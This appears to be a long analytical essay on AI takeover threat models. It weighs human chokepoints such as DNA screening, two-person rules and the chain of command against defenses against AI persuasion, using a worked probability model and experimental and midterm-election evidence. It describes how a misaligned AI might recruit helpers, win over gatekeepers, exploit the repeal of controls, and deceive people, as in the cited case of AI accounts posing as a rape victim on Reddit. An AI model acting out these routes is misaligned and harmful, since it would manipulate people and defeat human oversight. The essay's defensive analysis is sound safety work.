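People could lose control for good through a slow change of this kind, even if no AI sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces human work, voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence, and companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. DNA screening would not prevent this, but neither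 would a rule against deceptive chatbots, because everyone involved might be telling the truth.

### Whether elections, courts and armies are chokepoints

A proponent of the chokepoint argument can answer that political power also has gatekeepers. A candidate has to win an election, a judge can strike down an unlawful order, and an officer can refuse to carry one out. If these count as chokepoints, every route to power passes through at least one, and the original argument still holds in a broader form.

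*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could notice and stop it. But most of the remaining risk involves a head of government, who is much harder for a government to stop. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model, and because they assume obedient AI, they don't measure the risk from misaligned AI.

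The three political checks also work differently from a check on DNA, and from one another. Millions of people decide an election, so it isn't a chokepoint in the ordinary sense. More importantly, candidates are supposed to win by persuasion. Voters have no equivalent of a DNA reviewer's list of pathogens to check a candidate against, and if an AI has misled enough of them, counting their votes accurately won't correct the result.

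Elections do have one advantage over DNA screening, since voters can correct a mistake at the next election. This helps only if the next election still decides something. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a future in which voters still choose between candidates who offer them generous benefits, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

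Courts are a good defense against a leader who breaks the law, if someone brings a case and the government obeys the ruling. They offer much less protection against a lawful handover of decisions to an AI. A minister who follows bad advice from an AI, or a legislature that votes to let an AI allocate a budget, may be doing nothing a judge can forbid.

A chain of command comes closest to a real chokepoint, because a coup needs soldiers, and officers can withhold them. But controlling a fraction of the armed forces may be enough. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Persuasion can help plotters do this. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) gives the example of a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup, which becomes true if enough generals believe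 it.

Officers also matter less if machines do the fighting. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI to defend itself against other countries' AI. If the AI systems of two rival powers were both badly misaligned, she thinks they might cooperate against both governments. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, leaders will still need people, and those people can refuse orders.

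The broader form of the chokepoint argument therefore works partly, but it gives up the claim that motive and persuasion don't matter, because voters, judges and officers have to form judgments that persuasion can change. A persuasion defense still may not be the best way to protect them. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Hadshar also wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours. Like the rule that two employees must approve an export of model weights, these measures work whether or not an AI has influenced the would-be ruler. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power.

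### How many routes to takeover need persuasion

Linch, who writes for Forethought, thinks people concerned with AI safety underrate AI persuasion. They tend to treat it as one of many abilities to monitor, while he considers it among the most important. He argues that AI can already persuade about as well as people do, that it is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders fairly soon, and that this ability is key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. Even without a takeover, AI persuasion could leave people with false beliefs just when they have to make hard decisions about AI, or lock them into preferences they would have rejected after more thought.

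His idea of superhuman persuasion is fairly modest. He imagines an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but unable to hypnotize people or find arguments nobody can resist. He also counts building long relationships and movements as persuasion, and these matter more for gaining power than winning a single debate. Current systems do very well in short experimental conversations, but he rates their real-world persuasion somewhere between that of ordinary people and that of professionals.

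Linch has since qualified the argument, most of which he wrote before a November report on how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. He now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all of that research itself, and he leans toward making a pause in AI development the higher priority. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* had suggested one reason why persuasion might come later. Humans have competed at persuasion throughout their evolution but hardly at all at mathematics, so it may be easier for AI to surpass them at mathematics.

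The order in which AI research and persuasion speed up matters because an AI needs human helpers most while it can't yet act without them. If AI research speeds up first, a misaligned AI might soon be able to design better weapons or break into military systems, and could have less use for followers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also expects "far quicker paths" to power than politics. Persuasion defenses would then be most valuable for a limited period. The same is true of many chokepoints, though, since an AI that can do without human customers and employees could also get around some of the checks on those people.

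### Persuasion without deception

Most dedicated persuasion defenses look for lies, disguises or pressure. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that a persuader can be very effective without any of them. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. If the action also benefits the persuader, both sides gain.

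A persuader who has little to offer can still arrange deals among other people and take a share of the benefit. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate when the job carried blame and almost no formal authority. Senators held 203 committee seats, largely by seniority, and many wanted different ones. Johnson persuaded them to exchange seats. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed help on a vote, and traded one favor for another. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he could get them what they wanted and might stop if they crossed him.

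An AI could keep track of what far more people want than Johnson could, and find deals that no human broker would notice. Each deal would give it more information and access, which would help it find the next. Everyone who accepted might gain from their own deal and still prefer that the AI not become so powerful. But a person who refused would lose the whole benefit of their deal and do almost nothing to stop the others from accepting theirs.

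Training a model never to deceive would not prevent this, and a label that identifies it as an AI might even attract customers. Chokepoints would miss it too, unless one of the deals involved something controlled. Competition might help, because rival AIs would have to offer better terms and one of them could advise the customer. Binder isn't sure this would last, since the AI that found the best deals could use its profits to get further ahead. Johnson always needed the votes of colleagues who could turn against him, and an AI would be in the same position until it no longer needed the people it bargained with.

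### Institutions that treat manipulation as a separate risk

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but that July the European Union included harmful manipulation in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation in particular, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks. The EU's definition of manipulation includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it could apply to an AI that targeted a minister or a senior licensing official.

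Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Because the threshold concerns human misuse, it fits a propagandist better than a misaligned AI with its own aims.

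Both institutions evidently think that safeguards for weapons and computers do not cover every risk. Their decisions are weaker evidence about takeover, because an institution could list manipulation solely for the serious damage it can do to elections and individuals without leading to a takeover.

A different answer is to assume that some manipulation will succeed and prepare society to cope. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defenses, of which making AI pursue the right aims is only one. They call resilience the most neglected part today and say that it "must become central". They expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

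If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the speed, officials would have more time to notice that they had been relying too heavily on an AI adviser, and to take decisions back. Resilience would also help with slow or honest forms of influence, where a monitor has no deception to detect. But resilience is a much broader aim than stopping manipulation. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is more resilient, but its patients are no harder to deceive. Calling resilience neglected doesn't settle how much of the money should go to persuasion defenses. Some of it would go to chokepoints, since Kapoor and Narayanan also want better DNA screening.

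## A worked model of where the two views part

Simple arithmetic can show which facts the two sides would need to settle. Suppose a misaligned AI needs a human helper to get part of a virus genome, and finds one with probability *r*. The helper then has to pass two gates, such as the DNA maker's check on the order and an approval from the laboratory where the helper works. The numbers in this model are illustrative and chosen to make the sums easy, so the results are not estimates of any real risk.

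Let *r* be 0.5, and let each gate stop 90 percent of attempts. The plan works only if the AI finds a helper and both gates let the helper through:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

That is one chance in 200. A persuasion defense that halved *r* would halve the total, to 0.0025. If each gate stopped 95 percent of attempts, the share getting through each gate would halve, so two gates would cut the total to a quarter, 0.00125. Three gates would cut it to an eighth, which is why the chokepoint argument favors improving the gates.

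Halving *r* may also be harder than it sounds, because an AI can approach many people. If each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing and the AI approaches 500, it has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one helper. A defense that made everyone half as likely to agree would lower that chance only to about 92 percent.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) used the same method on a similar problem. He assumed that two terrorist groups were capable of nuclear violence and that each had a 30 percent chance per year of trying to get a weapon or the material for one. He multiplied the chances that an attempt would succeed, that the group could make a working bomb, and that it could deliver the bomb. With his example figures, the probability of an attack within ten years was 29 percent. He split the attempts into four routes: theft by outsiders,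 theft with an insider's help, purchase on the black market, and a gift from a state. The groups choose the insider route only 30 percent of the time, but it accounts for 45 percent of the risk because he assumed that it works more often than the others.

### When the AI can win over gatekeepers

The first calculation treats gatekeepers as people who make mistakes but whom nobody can persuade. Now suppose the AI wins over each gatekeeper with probability *k* = 0.2, and that a gatekeeper it has won over always opens the gate. The other 80 percent still miss one attempt in ten. Each gate therefore lets through

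0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

and the plan succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.039. That is nearly eight times the original figure.

The ranking of the defenses changes too. Raising the gates to 95 percent now lowers the total only to about 0.029, because better screening doesn't stop a reviewer who has decided to approve the order. Halving *k* lowers it to 0.018, about twice as large a reduction. Even if screening caught every dangerous order except those where the AI had won over the reviewer, the total would still be 0.02.

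Someone who relies on chokepoints has a good answer to this, which is to require more approvers. With two approvers at each gate instead of one, each as persuadable and careless as before, the total falls to about 0.003 if all four act independently. That is lower than it was when nobody could persuade a gatekeeper.

But if one message persuades either all four approvers or none of them, the total is about 0.10, more than thirty times as high. This might happen if they all asked the same AI assistant whether an order looked safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for keeping AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were unrelated, but in 10 percent of cases if they always failed in the same ones.

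It also matters who chooses the approvers. Imagine ten engineers with access to a company's model weights, each of whom the AI could win over with probability 0.2:

- If any one of them can copy the weights alone, the AI finds a willing engineer with a probability of 89 percent.
- If two must agree, and a willing engineer can pick the second, the probability is 62 percent.
- If two must agree, and the company picks the second at random, it is about 12 percent.

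A two-person rule can therefore be much weaker than it looks, and choosing the second person at random is a simple way to strengthen it. The calculations also depend on the AI being able to approach all ten engineers without any of them reporting it, which is doubtful when about eight would refuse.

Adding people can also cause problems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. One of his reasons was shirking, in which each person relies on the others to do the work. If two reviewers each became careless enough to catch only 70 percent of bad orders, together they would let through 9 percent, hardly better than one careful reviewer. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated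 a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, not evidence that extra guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit.

### When one event opens both gates

In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several safeguards at once. This happened at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on March 11, 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and its emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami flooded generators, batteries and the panels that distributed the power. Five of the plant's six units lost their main electricity supply within five minutes, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons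 Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* cites an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying that the tsunami had bypassed several layers of protection.

Before the accident, someone could have estimated the chance of losing all backup power by multiplying together the small chances that each generator or battery would break down. The result would have been far too low, because the same flood could reach all of them. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was cooled by air and stood above the water. Adding another generator of the same type as the flooded ones, in the same basement, would have given almost no extra protection.

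For chokepoints, the equivalent of the tsunami is a change in the rules. Suppose that with probability *c* = 0.1 the government has repealed the rule behind both gates, and that both then stand open. To see the effect of this alone, set *k* back to zero. The total is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0545

or about 5.5 percent. The first part, 0.05, is simply *r* × *c*, and no number of extra gates under the same rule can reduce it. Raising both gates to 95 percent lowers the total only to 5.1 percent.

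With all three quantities included, the chance of success is

*r* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*²], where *g* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.1

The table gives the results as percentages. In each row, *r* starts at 0.5 and the gates start at 90 percent.

| Situation | No new defense | Halve *r* | Raise gates to 95% | Halve *k* | Halve *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0, *c* = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | – | – |
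| *k* = 0.2, *c* = 0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | – |
| *k* = 0, *c* = 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 5.1 | – | 3.0 |
| *k* = 0.2, *c* = 0.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Halving *r* does best in the last two rows because, once the gates are open, the AI's only remaining obstacle is finding a helper. This counts against the view that only gatekeepers and rule-makers need protection from persuasion, even if ordinary politics, with no AI involved, brought down the rule. But the table leaves out cost, and halving *r* could be the most expensive item in it.

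The assumption that both gates are fully open is also severe. Some of the DNA makers that screened voluntarily would keep screening after a repeal. If each gate still stopped half of all attempts, the total would be 1.7 percent instead of 5.5. But Bunn expected security at nuclear sites to cluster around whatever each country's rules require. If DNA makers do the same, most of them would lower their standard after a single repeal.

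*c* grows over time. A control with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and one with a 10 percent yearly chance of repeal has a 35 percent chance. The value of 0.1 used above corresponds to about two years at the lower rate. If the AI waited ten years and nobody had restored the rule in the meantime, its chance of success would be about 20 percent without persuading any gatekeepers. These figures assume a constant yearly risk, and would overstate the danger if a control became harder to remove after surviving its first few years.

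Engineers address this problem by making safeguards different from one another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups parts that share features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment, because they are more likely to fail together. Two gates that depend on the same executive policy would belong in one group, since a new president could revoke that policy. A gate based on a statute and one based on a company's own security rules would belong in separate groups, because a president would find it much harder to remove both. The commission also cautions that uncertainty about how to group parts can make shared failures look more likely than they are.

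### Repeated attempts and exposure

So far the AI has made one attempt. If it could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.005 chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A gate that looks very safe against one determined person may therefore fail against an AI that can keep recruiting more people.

The chokepoint side's best reply is that failed attempts leave traces, which may lead the police to the conversations behind a refused order. Suppose half of all failed attempts end the whole campaign, because someone traces them to the AI and shuts it down. The chance that it ever succeeds, however many times it tries, is then

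0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.5) ≈ 0.01

With unlimited attempts, the AI is only about twice as likely to succeed as with one, because it is very likely to be exposed first. Even if people who refuse to help never report anything, and only failures at a gate can expose the AI, its chance of success rises only to 2 percent.

This strong argument explains why an imperfect gate can still be worth having, but it depends heavily on the exposure rate. If only one failed attempt in 100 ended the campaign, the AI would eventually succeed about a third of the time. Persuadable gatekeepers also weaken the argument. With *k* at 0.2 and half of all failures still ending the campaign, the AI succeeds 7.5 percent of the time.

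When a DNA maker refuses an order, it also catches only the helper. To end the campaign, investigators have to learn that an AI was behind it, find that AI, and stop every copy. They may need chat records, or a helper who is willing to talk. Bunn suggested ways to expose people in the nuclear black market, including anonymous tip lines, rewards, and stings in which agents pose as buyers or sellers. An AI company could similarly give its staff a private way to report suspicious approaches, or invent an engineer who seems open to persuasion and see which AI systems try to persuade them. Both measures target the persuader, so they are closer to persuasion defenses than to chokepoints. The chokepoint side's best reply may therefore depend partly on defenses that side considers unnecessary.

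Exposure also does little against a repeal. A repeal opens the same gates to every helper the AI sends, so their attempts are not independent. A campaign for repeal might be legal and conducted in public by people who sincerely want the change, which would leave investigators nothing to expose.

### What the evidence has to estimate

The disagreement now comes down to three quantities. Real-world cases, outside experiments, in which AI has led people to act are evidence about *r*. The record of insiders and of attempts to recruit them is evidence about *k*, and the political history of chip and DNA controls is evidence about *c*.

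Even rough estimates are useful. If *c* is zero, raising the gates used here to 95 percent does more good than halving *r* when *k* is below about 7 percent, and less good when *k* is above that. Once *k* passes 10 percent, halving *k* also does more good than improving the gates. The threshold for *c* is far lower. If *k* is zero, halving *r* becomes the better choice when the chance that the rule is gone is only half a percent. These thresholds would change with the strength of the gates, but the difference between them shows that an unreliable rule weakens the chokepoint argument much more than a few persuadable reviewers do.

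Reactor engineers can base such numbers on experience, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a national laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to persuade gatekeepers. When the record is thin, estimates can vary enormously. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to a factor of a billion. Bunn warns that choosing what to include in a model usually creates more uncertainty than choosing the numbers.

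This model leaves out a good deal. It treats *r*, *k* and *c* as separate, although an AI that became more persuasive would probably raise all three. It holds the strength of the gates constant, but a helper could look for the most careless of about 200 DNA makers. It also ignores how opponents adapt. Bunn expected better security to lead some terrorists to recruit more people and to discourage others. In one of his examples, stronger security also reduced the number of attempts by a fifth.

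The number of gates can also fall as AI takes over work that used to require a skilled person. In *Who Should We Fear More*, a similar model of biological attacks, Sandberg and Nelson found that powerful actors are the most likely source of an attack that takes many steps. As the number of steps falls, weaker but far more numerous actors can quickly become the more likely source. An ordinary person recruited through a chatbot would usually be one of these weaker actors.

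The largest omission is any route to power that has no gate, such as a politician's trust in a dishonest AI adviser. The risk from such routes adds to every figure in the table, and stronger gates would not reduce it.

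## Whether AI persuasion gets people to act outside experiments

The worked model used an invented value, 0.5, for *r*, the chance that a misaligned AI finds a willing helper. Evidence about the real value is mixed. In experiments, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do, but they have so far had little visible effect in elections and online propaganda.

### AI against expert persuaders

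In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data, so they could not quietly change them to get a better result.

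In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

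| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

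The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. The claims' accuracy mattered less, because participants could hardly tell the false ones from the true ones.

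An AI posing as an engineer's colleague would have to write like a colleague, so it would lose this advantage. But it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could talk to many engineers at once.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. These decisions are even less similar to a decision to smuggle out model weights.

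Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, the researchers again surveyed participants from the first three experiments, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Donors got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Someone who has to order DNA, wait for it and work on it for months would need a more lasting conviction, or an AI that kept talking to them.

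Earlier experiments found similar immediate effects. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, AI systems argued for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video ads did. The Spokesman-Review quotes a Trump supporter who ended a conversation by writing that Kamala Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy" and that they might vote for her, though telling a chatbot this is much weaker evidence of action than a vote would be.

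The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger set of experiments, in which more than 76,000 participants discussed over 700 political issues with 19 models. According to Simon, conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on average and were 41 to 52 percent more effective than a single written message. Extra training in persuasion increased the effect more than making the model bigger did, and tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographic group added little.

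Linch cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and that the reduction remained two months later. But the AI in that study argued people out of false beliefs, which may be easier than talking them into dangerous acts.

### The 2026 midterms and covert propaganda

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Democrats then won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat even though he was one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, or fabricated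 videos. Republican strategists said that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads (Javaid, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) takes the result as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. He argues that if the ads had persuaded many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

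This is weak evidence about what a persuasive AI could do. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and Chow reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races. More importantly, "AI-generated" describes how a campaign made an ad. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) also counts ads that AI merely enhanced. Viewers can't argue with these ads, so the ads don't test the long conversations that worked in experiments.

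Some campaigns did try having chatbots converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who decided to let chatbots text voters even though he is "personally pretty against AI". Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but few voters want one. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, less than 1 percent, replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio.

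Other figures are a little higher. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells the service, said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

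If everyone who replied in Wisconsin had moved by 12.9 points, as people did in the experiments, the average change across all 1.1 million recipients would have been about 0.12 points. Even a very persuasive chatbot would have had almost no effect on the electorate. Texts are also a weak medium in general. Research described in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* found that they had only a small effect on whether people vote.

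Few voters sought an AI's opinion, either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research that found that people who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of an election, and much less often ask whom to vote for.

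Covert propaganda has a similar problem. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on influence operations that used its models. The report rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far their material spread, and none scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. However, these operations used models that are now old, and OpenAI could only report the ones it had found. Iranian state propagandists have since used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion is still in question. Tadepalli also doubts that fake accounts in the debate over chip exports changed many minds.

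### Getting people to listen

Participants in experiments have agreed to listen, whereas voters can delete a text without reading it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour and excluded those who failed an engagement check. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such a study may not hold their opinions very strongly.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Writing the messages with AI costs almost nothing, but this lowers the total by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to find people willing to read them.

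Linch gives more weight to the weak results in the field than to the experiments, but he also describes a case in which AI scored much higher outside the laboratory. OpenAI compared its GPT-4o model's arguments with those of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Paid raters put the model at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile of human users. The AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others.

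This suggests that tests which forbid lying may underestimate what a misaligned AI could do. But the findings are hard to check because the university decided not to publish them. People on that forum have also chosen to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well an AI can persuade people who don't want to hear them.

But hundreds of millions of people choose to use general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Chail created Sarai himself, and a politician with a trusted AI adviser would read its messages because they are useful. A misaligned AI in either position would already have the attention that campaign chatbots didn't get. The midterms are therefore reassuring about AI systems that approach strangers, but much less so about those that people already consult.

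Identity checks would therefore help mainly where AI already struggles, by keeping it from reaching strangers under false names. Labeling messages as AI-generated looks less promising, since it did not make them less persuasive in research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### One helper among millions

A political campaign needs to shift many voters slightly, whereas a misaligned AI trying to obtain part of a virus genome may need to persuade only one person to take a serious risk. The average change in opinion is a poor measure of how often that would happen, because it could stay near zero even if a few people changed their minds completely.

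Even a large experiment could easily miss such people. If none of *n* people does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If researchers tried to recruit 6,923 people, as many as took part in Hackenburg's experiments, and every one refused, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300. At that rate, an AI that reached a million similar people might find more than 400 helpers.

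A reply rate of 1 percent is therefore poor for a campaign but might be enough for a recruiter, who could ignore everyone who didn't answer. The Wisconsin chatbot got more than 10,000 people to answer, but most of them would lack the skill, laboratory or job that a difficult plan requires. Texting a million strangers would also give each of them a chance to report the recruiter. A companion chatbot could avoid this problem by looking for helpers among its own users, some of whom might not want to report it.

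The Chail and Gavalas cases show that people have taken dangerous actions while deeply involved with a chatbot. We can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar conversations led to nothing. It is also unclear how much either chatbot contributed. Still, they make a value of zero for *r* hard to defend if the AI can reach enough people and the task is simple. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could find a virologist.

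Research on companionship helps explain how a chatbot might keep someone's attention long enough to get them to act. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute summarized its studies of nearly 100,000 people. Over time, some participants sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, a pattern she compares to addiction. AI systems that tried moderately hard to build a relationship created the strongest attachment. The institute also found that AI systems were better than people at deception. An attached user gives a chatbot many more chances to request an action, though the user may not comply.

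### One official over months

An AI that needs a particular licensing officer's cooperation can't switch to someone easier to persuade when the officer says no, but it can spend months trying to change that officer's mind. None of the experiments described above tested months of persuasion aimed at one person, and their results are hard to apply to it.

Some evidence suggests that officials would be harder to persuade than the average participant. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An officer who handles chip licenses every day knows far more than either group. Officers also have colleagues they trust, whereas the human persuaders in the experiments were strangers. Hackenburg et al. think the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already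 knows.

Trust could also favor the AI, since an officer may come to trust an assistant that has helped for a year. The assistant can also repeat an argument before the effect of the last conversation fades, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repeated conversations add up in this way. Personalization might also matter more than it did in the institute's experiments, where knowing someone's age and politics added little. An assistant that reads an officer's email might learn about debts, grudges and fears, which are more useful to a manipulator.

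Even if the AI changed the officer's opinion, the officer might not act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behavior could be unrelated. The fact-heavy conversations that changed opinions most were also less effective at getting people to take political action. Nobody can therefore calculate from a 13-point change in opinion how likely an officer is to approve a bad license.

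### Trials that would settle the matter

The most useful trial would take place outside a paid survey and measure an action that takes people's own time or money. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from a human volunteer, or no texts, and then check public records to see who voted. The comparison would have to include everyone assigned to each group, not only those who replied, to account for the difficulty of getting people's attention. A charity could run the same kind of trial with monthly donations. Turnout and donations are much easier to influence than a crime, but these trials would show whether the AI keeps its lead over humans when people can ignore its messages.

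The trial should also last for months, allow repeated conversations, and use current models. Linch notes that academic research lags well behind new systems, so a disappointing result with an old model may be out of date by publication.

To study officials, researchers could ask volunteers in similar jobs to let an AI try to influence them at some point over the following year. The volunteers would rule on dummy applications without knowing which decisions the AI was trying to influence. They would probably be more suspicious than usual because they had agreed to this, so the trial would tend to understate the danger. It would be more honest than the Zurich experiment, whose subjects never consented.

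Trials will probably always be too small to detect the few people an AI could persuade to help with a dangerous act. AI companies could learn more from their own records by counting how often a conversation about such an act came before a real attempt and how often it did not. For the flags alleged in the Gavalas lawsuit, that would mean counting the other users who set off as many flags but never went out to attempt anything.

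## Whether the people who run chokepoints can be recruited

In the worked model, *k* is the chance that an AI wins over a gatekeeper. When *k* is above about 7 percent, stricter screening helps less than making helpers harder to find. Nobody has measured *k* for a real AI system, but people have long recruited guards, clerks and scientists, and some of those cases are well documented.

### Insiders at guarded sites

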